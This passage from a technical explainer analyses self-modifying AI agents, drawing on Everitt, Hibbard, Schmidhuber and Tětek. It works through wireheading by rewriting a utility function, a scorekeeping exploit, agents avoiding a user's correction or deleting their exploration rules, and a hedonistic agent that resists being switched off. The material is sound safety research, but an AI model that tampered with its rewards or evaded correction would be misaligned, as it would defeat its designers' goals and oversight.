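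The formulas differ in which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to be in charge:

| | The agent expects its present policy to choose its later actions | The agent expects the installed policy to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| **Present utility function scores the future** | Ignorant | Realistic |
| **Future utility functions score the future** | Hedonistic | Hedonistic with foresight |

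The chess agent chooses differently under each definition. In the second and third rows below, it types the command along with a good move.

| Chess agent | Value of never typing the command | Value of typing it now | What the agent does | Result by its first utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it | 2 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 2.4 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2.4 | Plays on | 6 |

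### Why the hedonistic agent changes its goal

If the hedonistic agent types the command, it scores 1 at every step from then on. Its total is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 here, which is the highest any policy can reach. This is the whole proof of Theorem 14 in the paper, that setting the utility function to 1 everywhere is optimal for a hedonistic agent after any history and with any move.

The chess agent also has no reason to delay the rewrite. Playing one more good move first would be worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$, less than the 10 it expects from rewriting immediately. The new function already scores the step on which the agent types the command, so the agent can play its move on that step at random too. It then earns only 2 by its first utility function.

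Everitt and colleagues also considered the hedonistic agent with foresight, which knows that its later self will play badly. It still changes its utility function, because bad moves also score 1 under the new one.

What the agent does next depends on details outside the model. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving so it can keep receiving perfect scores, and people may find it hard to stop the agent. In a milder case, it does not care whether it is switched off.

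### Why the ignorant agent doesn't care

The ignorant agent evaluates the future with its present utility function, so it has no incentive to install a function that always returns 1. But it expects to keep following its present policy whichever function it installs. The chess agent therefore values a good move at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$ whether or not it also types the command. If it types the command, it will actually get $0.6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$.

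Theorem 15 generalises this. Suppose two policies differ only in which successor they install after some history. The choice of successor does not affect the current step's score, the probability of any observation, or the actions the agent expects to take later. The two policies therefore have the same ignorant value, so whether an optimal ignorant agent modifies itself depends on how it breaks ties.

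An agent can behave like this even if it is aware of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that its model of the world could fully include self-modification while its value function ignored the effects.

Outside the model, a move often also modifies the agent, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose a chess move earns 0.7 but also damages the agent, so that it plays at random afterwards. The ignorant agent values this move at $0.7 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.1$ and makes it, although its true value is 2.5.

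Some standard learning algorithms don't account for the possibility that their actions will be altered. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones their policy picks, for example because a supervisor steps in or a part breaks. Q-learning updates its estimates as if it will be free to take the best action at the next step. They proved that it therefore learns the policy that would be best if nothing altered its actions, so it ignores supervisors but also fails to avoid damaging itself. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take the alterations into account. SARSA can do either, depending on whether its update uses the action the policy picked or the one the agent carried out.

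### Why the realistic agent's successors serve its first utility function

The realistic agent values typing the command at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$, so it plays on. Theorem 16 is the general result. Let $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ be the realistic Q-value calculated with the agent's first utility function $u_1$, and suppose that its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by that measure. Then at every history $h$ that the agent reaches, the policy $\pi_t$ in charge at that point satisfies

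$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,\pi_1(h)).$$

The agent may have rewritten itself many times by then, but it still picks an action that is optimal by $u_1$.

A realistic agent has nothing to gain from modifying itself in this model. A single policy that never modified itself could produce the same pattern of actions and observations as any chain of successors. Everitt and colleagues show that the two would have the same value, so the highest value is always available without modification. This leaves open whether some other optimal policy might install a bad successor, so it does not yet prove the theorem.

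#### The proof by induction

The proof is by induction on time steps. The initial policy $\pi_1$ picks an optimal action by assumption. Suppose the agent has reached history $h$ and its current policy $\pi_t$ picks an action that is optimal under $u_1$. This action consists of a move $m$ and a successor policy $\pi_{t+1}$. The proof must show that $\pi_{t+1}$ also picks an optimal action, whatever the agent observes next.

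Suppose instead that after some observation $e^*$ the successor would pick a worse action than $\pi_1$ would. At $h$, the agent could have made the same move $m$ and installed $\pi_1$. Write $W(\pi,e)$ for the realistic value, by $u_1$, of having policy $\pi$ in charge after move $m$ and observation $e$. The difference between the two options is

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,(m,\pi_1)) - Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,(m,\pi_{t+1})) = \gamma \sum_e P(e \mid h,m)\,\big[\,W(\pi_1,e) - W(\pi_{t+1},e)\,\big].$$

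Modification-independence makes this equation true. The two options involve the same move, so the agent expects the same observations with the same probabilities, and $u_1$ gives the current step the same score, so that term cancels. Modification-independence also ensures that the best value the agent can reach from here on does not depend on its past modifications.

Because $\pi_1$ is optimal at every history, no bracket in the sum is negative, and the bracket for $e^*$ is positive. The agent's belief has full support, meaning that it gives every observation a positive probability. The term for $e^*$ is therefore positive, so the difference is greater than zero.

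So installing $\pi_1$ would have been better than installing $\pi_{t+1}$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi_t$ picked an optimal action. The successor must therefore act optimally after every observation, and the same argument applies to the successor it installs.

The proof that the best plan stays best after new evidence used the same technique, but it required the assumption that the utility function would not change. Here the agent can change its utility function, yet it still acts as if it had not.

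Suppose a new chess program plays well unless the opponent makes one rare reply, which has probability 0.01 and makes the program play at random from then on. Installing the program lowers the agent's expected utility by $0.9 \times 0.01 \times (6-2) = 0.036$. An exact maximiser refuses even so small a loss, but an agent that makes small errors might accept it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that the guarantee does not hold for imperfect optimisers.

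#### Changes that the theorem allows

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in ways that are harmless as judged by $u_1$. It could halve every score in its utility function without changing how it ranks actions. It could also install the function that always returns 1, if it knew that its later self would break every tie in favour of good chess. The agent cares about what its successor wants only because that affects what the successor will do.

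*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends this work, defines an agent as preserving its reward function if every policy that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the present one. Switching to a function that always returns 1 doesn't count as preservation, because that function makes every policy optimal, including those that are bad under the present function.

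### Hibbard's earlier proposition

Four years earlier, Hibbard (2012) proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, where each policy also picks an action and its own successor. He assumed that the discount rate is constant and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. He also assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since a change that gains nothing is not worth the effort. Under these assumptions, his optimal policy $\pi^*$ always chooses itself as its successor.

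His proof is also by contradiction. If $\pi^*$ chose another policy $\pi'$ after some history, then $\pi'$ would have to be strictly better. It would then be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could come next. So at that later history, the action and successor that $\pi'$ picks would be worth more than those that $\pi^*$ picks, which contradicts the definition of $\pi^*$ as the policy that picks the best action and successor at every history.

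Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The result depends largely on Hibbard's rule for ties. An ignorant agent with the same rule would also leave itself alone, because it thinks that every modification ties with doing nothing. Theorem 16 guarantees that the agent's actions will be optimal by $u_1$ however it breaks ties. This is more useful to a designer, who wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

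The assumption of a constant discount rate matters too. Suppose the voucher holder, who plans on day 0 to wait for the 15 but on day 10 will prefer the 10, could edit her utility function on day 0. She would gain by locking in the weights she now gives to days 10 and 11, because she would then wait for the 15. An agent that foresees that its preferences will otherwise shift, and that judges outcomes by its present utility function, has a reason to modify itself.

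Hibbard also considered whether his result would stop an agent from improving its beliefs. He argued that an agent can't judge a more accurate model of the world by looking ahead, because it would have to look ahead using its existing model. Instead, it has to compare the models with its past observations, as it does when it learns by conditioning. In his framework, an agent can therefore revise its beliefs without changing its utility function.

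### The Gödel machine

The agents in these theorems are perfect optimisers from the start, so rewriting themselves can't make them better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts out mediocre and improves itself by proving theorems. It contains an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the present one, and the machine switches when it finds both.

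Schmidhuber proved that the machine would not miss a larger improvement by accepting the first small one it found. Keeping the present program includes continuing the search and making any switch the search later leads to, so a proof that switching now is better than keeping the present program also shows that switching now is better than waiting. The value of the new program likewise takes into account every later version of itself that it would install.

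Schmidhuber calls each switch "globally optimal", but it is optimal only compared with what the machine's own proof searcher would otherwise have found. The machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some improvements may have no proof from its axioms. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. If they describe the hardware incorrectly, a valid proof could lead the machine to make a harmful change.

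The proofs the machine needs may still be quite short, because it only has to show which of two expected utilities is higher, not calculate either one. For example, if a new version of a subroutine would run twice as fast and take almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that switching is worthwhile without knowing how much it would gain.

Schmidhuber's machine counts as realistic because it judges the future by its present utility function and takes its successors into account. It may rewrite its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that switches whenever it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Like Hibbard's agent, the strict version does not modify itself when options tie. The relaxed version may make harmless changes, like the agents in Theorem 16.

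### What the guarantee leaves out

#### Histories that the agent does not reach

Theorem 16 covers only the histories the agent reaches by its own choices. Suppose the chess agent never opens with a rook's pawn. It could install a program that plays terribly after that opening, and the program would still be optimal by the realistic Q-value, because the opening never occurs.

Everitt and colleagues remark that this should never affect what the agent does, which is correct as long as the agent always carries out its own choices. If a supervisor or a faulty component made the pawn move for it, the theorem would no longer apply to how it would play.

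#### Consequences that the agent cannot predict

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, which Everitt and colleagues wanted later work to relax. This assumption is hard to satisfy because, as Hibbard (2015) explains in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, an agent considering an upgrade to its computing power can't use its present computer to work out everything it would do with a better one. He proposed that the agent instead learn a model of its own performance, much as one can estimate how strong a chess program will be from how many moves ahead it searches. Such a model gives the agent statistical confidence in its successor but doesn't prove how the successor will behave.

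*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether a program will keep a given property through its next self-modification. An agent can still make only the changes it can prove safe, as the Gödel machine does, but it will then refuse some good ones.

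Agents that judge changes by trial face a different problem. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that revise their own learning methods using limited data. An agent that keeps whichever revision has scored best so far can overfit, mistaking luck for improvement. It may also adopt a family of models so large that it no longer has enough data to tell them apart. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that people may then be unable to correct the agent, because it no longer draws general lessons from their feedback. Theorem 16 does not apply to such agents, since they are wrong about what their modifications will do.

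#### Modifications that affect the world directly

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* divides modification-independence into separate assumptions and shows how each could fail. One is that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them it will cooperate. Another is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. This fails if an agent can learn something useful by altering its reward function and watching how its user reacts. The last is that the agent's rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function it has.

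Privacy fails in Omohundro's example of an agent that adds a taste for retaliation to its utility function and shows the change to an opponent. Suppose the opponent will certainly attack if the agent doesn't change, but will attack with a probability of only 0.1 if it sees the new utility function. The agent loses 5 if it is attacked and another 1 if it retaliates. The change reduces its expected loss from 5 to $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$, so a realistic agent makes it. But if the opponent attacks anyway, the agent will retaliate, which is a mistake by its original utility function because the harm is already done.

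The proof of Theorem 16 fails here for the same reason the proof about evidence failed in counterfactual mugging. Making the successor act better after an attack also makes an attack more likely. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that many different systems might make similar changes for such strategic reasons.

The model also depends on a clear line between the agent and its environment. Tětek and colleagues note that if an agent is part of the world, it may be impossible to define which of its actions are self-modifications.

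#### Tampering with observations

The chess agent's first utility function is the latest reward it receives. Suppose it finds another bug, this time in the scorekeeping program, and can make that program send a reward of 1 at every step. Its first utility function values this at 10 and playing well at 6, so a realistic agent exploits the bug. It gives up chess without changing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result does not rule this out.

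Hibbard's 2012 paper was mainly about this problem. He proposed defining an agent's utility by the state of the world according to its learned model, instead of by its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the next value of a variable in its environment. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it has a reason not to.

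He then needed his proposition about self-modification to show that such an agent would not switch to a utility function that false observations could satisfy. The approach requires designers to describe what they care about in terms that will match something in a model the agent has not learned yet. He supported the approach with two small examples instead of a general proof.

#### A bad first utility function

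Under Theorem 16, an agent protects a mistaken utility function just as well as a good one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on certain tiles.

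In a small grid world, the optimal policy for each agent design follows from the rules. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises whatever reward it will observe, so it sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds. A realistic agent avoids both the user and the tiles and collects rocks. An ignorant agent does not account for the coming correction, so it does not avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as its designers intended.

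A realistic agent may also delete parts of its own design that it expects to lower its utility. Suppose the designers make the chess agent play 10% of its moves at random to keep learning. It then averages $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ per move, for a total of 5.6. If it expects to learn nothing useful from the random moves, it will remove the rule to get 6. Everitt and colleagues give exploration as one example, along with the incentive to stop learning what to value.

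Hibbard (2015) considers a similar case, in which an agent maximises human values as they stand at a reference date, and its design moves this date forward as time passes. Whenever the agent makes a decision, it judges the whole future by human values at the current reference date, so it may choose to delete the part of its design that moves the date.

### Whether the theorems support "if and only if"

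In their abstract, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Theorem 16 supports the "if" direction, as long as its assumptions hold and "harmless" means harmless by the agent's first utility function. They acknowledge that realistic agents do well by this measure almost by definition, because the realistic Q-value is the expected utility, by the first function, of what will really happen. The theorem adds that every later policy will also act optimally, however the agent breaks ties.

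The "only if" claim has less support, because it would require every other kind of agent to be at risk, and some are not. An ignorant agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement never modifies itself, at least in a model where any modification can be combined with any move. A hedonistic agent that is already certain of a perfect score at every step has no reason to change its utility function.

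A designer could also write a utility function that penalises modifications. This would restrain an ignorant agent, which judges each modification by its current utility function, but not a hedonistic agent, which judges it by the new one. Everitt and colleagues mention such penalties but exclude them from the model by assuming modification-independence. They had a practical reason to do so, since it is hard to write a penalty that spares useful changes such as faster code.

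The claim is easier to defend if "harmless" means that every optimal policy is safe in every environment, however it breaks ties. Theorems 14 and 15 then give counterexamples for the hedonistic and ignorant designs, because each has optimal policies that can perform arbitrarily badly by the first utility function. The theorems cover only the designs in the table, so they do not settle whether, for instance, an agent that maximised Pettigrew's weighted average of its past, present and future utilities would be safe.

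Later writers sometimes leave out conditions that the claim needs to be true. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents judging the future by the current utility function as necessary and sufficient for harmless self-modification. The ignorant agent also judges the future this way, but it may still make harmful changes to itself, as the same passage notes. An agent must also foresee what its successor will do. Even then, the two conditions guarantee safety only if the agent optimises perfectly and its modifications have no other effects.

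## How much change or error an optimal choice can absorb

Theorem 16 covers only an agent that always finds the exact best action. Agents that work from estimates sometimes misjudge an action's value, and designers often adjust a reward function without wanting to change what the agent does. In both cases, the agent's choice stays the same until the Q-values change enough to make a different action the best.

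### Reward changes that leave every choice alone

An agent gets reward $R(s,a,s')$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward also preserves the ranking if the task never ends, because it raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$.

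If the task can end early, adding a positive constant to every reward gives the agent more reason to keep going. Suppose a robot can either finish a job for a reward of 5, after which it gets nothing more, or idle forever for a reward of 0 per step, so it should finish. If the designer adds 1 to every reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing is worth 6 and idling is worth 10, so the robot idles.

Designers often add less uniform rewards to guide an agent that has not yet found the main reward, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with a bicycle that moves back and forth along a line of four positions. Each move earns −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. The designer adds 3 for every forward move. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move earns −1, so every round trip earns 1, and without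 discounting the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a program learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

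$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the four bicycle positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still adds 3 to the reward, but a backward move now subtracts 3. These changes cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is −2, as it was before the designer changed the rewards.

The proof starts from the recursion for the optimal Q-values under the old rewards. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

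$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first three terms in the bracket are the new reward $R'$, so the function $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ satisfies the recursion for optimal Q-values under $R'$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, only one function satisfies this recursion, so $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ is the new optimal Q-function.

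Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in state $s$. Because $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, the order of the actions and the action gap stay the same. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in any state where the task has ended. The robot idles because the designer's added constant doesn't meet this requirement. To meet it, the designer who adds 1 to each ordinary step would have to add 10 to the last one. Finishing would then be worth 15 and idling 10, restoring the original gap of 5.

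A potential can also be seen as a first guess at how good each state is. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. So a designer who rewrites the reward function this way only changes the agent's starting estimates.

### Whether other changes are safe

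Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An added reward must come from a potential to guarantee that the agent's policy stays optimal in every environment and for every original reward function. A designer who knows more about the environment can safely make other changes.

According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), if the designer knows how actions lead to states but not what the original rewards are, an added reward is safe for every original reward function exactly when, in each reachable state, all available actions have the same optimal Q-value under the added reward alone.

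If the designer also knows the original reward function $R_1$, the possibilities are much wider. Skalse and colleagues proved that a new function $R_2$ has the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. As *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the designer can pick any new value $\Psi(s)$ for each state. The rewards must then let the old optimal actions reach that value and make every other action fall short of it.

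The condition doesn't limit how far the other actions fall short, so a change that keeps the best action best can reorder the rest freely. It may make the second-best action disastrous, which matters if the agent sometimes misses the best one. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, which allows far fewer changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if they differ by positive rescaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same.

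Redistributing reward among outcomes is safe only while the agent's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 4 or gamble on a coin it thinks is fair. One reward function gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and another does the reverse. The gamble has an expected reward of 5 under both, so the agent gambles. If it then learns that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the expected reward becomes 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so the agent still gambles under the first but takes the sure reward under the second.

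Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a redistributed reward function can give that action any expected reward. Finding the same behaviour under a new reward function in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the proof that it preserves optimal policies holds for any transition probabilities.

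### The margin that protects a choice

Most changes to a reward function fit none of these patterns, but a small change still cannot overturn a clear preference. Suppose that a change moves no Q-value at history $h$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and that the action gap there is greater than $2\varepsilon$. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $b$ any other. Then

$$Q'(h,a^*) \;\ge\; Q(h,a^*) - \varepsilon \;>\; Q(h,b) + \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q'(h,b),$$

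so $a^*$ is still best. The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the best action loses $\varepsilon$ and its closest rival gains $\varepsilon$. For the farmer without a forecast, whose gap is 1, the choice stands if each value moves by less than 0.5.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Shaping can move every Q-value by a million without changing any choice, because it moves them together.

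#### Errors in the rewards

To apply the margin, one has to know how far a change in the rewards can move the Q-values. Suppose that no reward changes by more than $\delta$. Under any fixed policy, the expected total then changes by at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The optimal Q-values also change by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The old optimal policy loses at most that much value, so the new optimal value can't be lower than the old one by more than this amount. Swapping the two reward functions in the argument shows that it can't be higher by more than this amount either.

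With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, no optimal Q-value changes by more than 0.1, so every choice with a gap above 0.2 stays optimal. The chess agent gets 6 by playing well forever. One careless move that earns 0.2, followed by good play, gets it $0.2 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.6$. The gap is 0.4, so the agent will still avoid the careless move. Typing the command that replaces its utility function is worth only 2.4 to a realistic agent. That gap is 3.6, so the agent would still avoid the command after any reward change smaller than 0.18 per step.

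With a longer horizon ($\gamma = 0.99$), the same change of 0.01 can move the Q-values by 1. The careless move's Q-value is still only 0.4 below the best move's, so the change could lead the agent to choose it. But typing the command now spoils many more moves that the agent cares about, so its gap rises to 39.6. An agent's preference for keeping its utility function can therefore be much more robust than its preference for one good move over another.

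#### Errors in the beliefs

Errors in beliefs can do more damage. The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of next observations. Suppose this distance is at most $\eta$ at every history.

Tětek and colleagues bound the effect by imagining two runs of the same policy, one under each belief. It is possible to match up the runs so that they get the same next observation with probability at least $1-\eta$. They then still agree after $t$ observations with probability at least $(1-\eta)^t$. As long as they agree, they earn the same scores. Once they part, their scores can differ by as much as 1 per step. Adding up the possible differences, and comparing the best policies as before, gives

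$$|Q'^*(h,a) - Q^*(h,a)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-(1-\eta)^t\big) = \frac{\eta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\eta)}.$$

(Tětek and colleagues treat the current step's score as already settled, which makes their bound smaller by a factor of $\gamma$.)

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.92, compared with 0.1 for a reward error of the same size. A reward error changes the reward on each step by at most 0.01, but a wrong prediction can permanently change the agent's course. A choice now needs a gap above 1.83 to be safe. The chess agent's refusal to type the command has a large enough gap, but its preference for a good move over a careless one doesn't.

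#### The loss when the choice changes

A change can overturn a choice only if the two actions were close in value, so the loss is limited. Tětek and colleagues prove that if no policy's value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy that is best after the change is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the old best policy, measured by the original values. The change can raise the new policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$ and lower the old policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$, so a gap larger than $2\varepsilon$ would have kept the old policy ahead. With a reward change of 0.01 per step, the agent therefore loses at most 0.2 over its whole future.

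This low limit applies to an agent that consistently maximises one slightly wrong utility function. An agent whose estimates are wrong in a different way at each history can do worse. Suppose each of its Q-values is off by up to $\varepsilon$ and it always takes the action that looks best. Each choice can then be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, and these losses can add up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 2 instead of 0.2.

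### Imperfect agents that modify themselves

The difference between consistent and inconsistent error grows much larger when the agent can rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues study four kinds of imperfect agent in the model that Everitt and colleagues used. For each, they ask how far the agent's future value at step $t$ could fall below the value still attainable. They do not discount this loss back to the start, so a loss at step 100 counts as much as one at step 1.

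| Kind of agent | What is wrong with it | Largest loss at step $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-optimiser | Accepts actions worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\,1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 on |
| Misaligned | Its scores are off by up to $\delta$ | $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | Its beliefs are off by up to $\eta$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\eta))$ | 1.65 |
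| Impatient | It discounts the future too steeply | Depends on both discount factors | About 87 out of 100 |

The first three examples use an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the largest possible total 10. In the last example, the agent uses $\gamma = 0.9$ when the correct value is 0.99, which makes the largest possible total 100.

#### Errors in knowledge do not grow

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents optimise perfectly, but with a wrong utility function, belief or discount factor, respectively. By Theorem 16, their successors keep acting optimally by the same wrong standard. The error causes some loss, but the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst-case loss, and the bound on it is the same at every step.

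The loss can still be large. Suppose the impatient agent can have seven steps of perfect scores followed by nothing, or seven steps of nothing followed by perfect scores forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

These bounds are for the worst case, but random errors don't necessarily do much less harm. Tětek and colleagues construct an environment in which each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by $\delta$, and an agent still loses $\delta/(2(1-\gamma))$ on average, a quarter of the worst case.

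#### Errors in choosing can grow exponentially

The $\varepsilon$-optimiser knows its utility function, the environment and the right discount factor, but it may choose an action worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best. If its future value at step $t$ is $L$ below the best possible, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}L$ at the first step. The agent's first choice must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so $L$ can be at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. This limit grows exponentially with $t$ until it exceeds the largest possible loss. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers Theorem 16.

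Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Their agent has two actions, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and each policy takes one action and installs the next policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the first step, the bad actions lower the total discounted score by only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$, within the permitted 0.01.

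Self-modification makes this possible because each handover can lower the standard. The first policy would meet the standard at any history, because it always hands over to a chain that goes wrong 66 steps later. The second policy is one step closer to the collapse and so loses 0.0106, which is more than the 0.01 the standard allows. An agent that kept to the first policy's standard at every step would never fall more than 0.01 short.

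The bound is also an average over observations, so all of the loss may come from a rare observation. For example, an agent with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 could install the chess program that plays at random after one rare reply.

The agent has little reason to mind this, because it never loses more than $\varepsilon$ by its own discounted utility. The result should worry designers who care about the distant future and included a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable. Discounting less slows the decline. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted loss does not reach its maximum until step 918. But a higher $\gamma$ also raises the bounds for misaligned and ignorant agents, so an intermediate discount factor may give the best guarantee when an agent has several kinds of error.

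Tětek and colleagues say their results do not imply that every such agent would do this badly. The collapse requires each policy to pick a successor that is almost as bad as its tolerance allows, and an agent whose mistakes were unbiased might drift far more slowly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. The theorem shows that a small error in choosing removes the guarantee, but it does not predict how fast a real system would lose its goals. Telling the agent that it is fallible might not help, because its reasoning about its fallibility would be subject to the same error.

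### Changes that raise utility but undermine learning

An agent may also lose its ability to learn even if each change it approves is correct by its own measure. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, earlier titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studies a learner that can enlarge the set of prediction rules it chooses from. The learner makes a change whenever it can prove, given its limited data, that the change immediately raises its utility.

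In the paper's example, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ points. Raising the degree never makes the fit to the existing data worse and often makes it better, so the agent may keep raising it. But with ten data points and degree 9, a perfect fit is guaranteed even if the labels came from coin tosses, so it is no evidence that the polynomial will classify the next number correctly.

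The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of examples the rules can fit however those examples are labeled. The paper's main theorem concerns guarantees that some fixed number of examples is enough to learn to a given accuracy and confidence, whatever the source of the data. A self-modifying learner keeps such a guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

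Limiting each separate set of rules is not enough to limit what the agent can fit by changing from one set to another. Suppose every change leaves the agent with a single rule, but for any labelling of any set of points, some possible change gives it a rule that matches. Each set then has a VC dimension of zero, but the agent can still fit any labelling through its changes.

Other kinds of change matter only if they affect which rules are available or which machine the agent runs on. Switching to a different learning algorithm does no harm if the set of rules is limited and the new algorithm still finds the best-fitting rule. No algorithm can restore the guarantee if the set is unlimited. An agent that moves to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can become unable to learn something it could learn before.

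The theorem does not contradict Theorem 16. A realistic agent would foresee the later harm from learning badly and refuse the change, whereas the learner in the paper judges each change by its immediate effect.

The evidence that such an agent would ruin itself is weaker than the boundary theorem. The paper proves that it would do so only if its utility function directly rewards a larger VC dimension and a suitable enlargement is always available. If the utility function rewards only a better fit, the agent could cross the boundary but need not. Losing a learning guarantee that holds for all sources of data is also less serious than failing to learn. The paper acknowledges that modern deep learning often performs far better than such worst-case bounds predict.

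#### Two conditions for accepting a change

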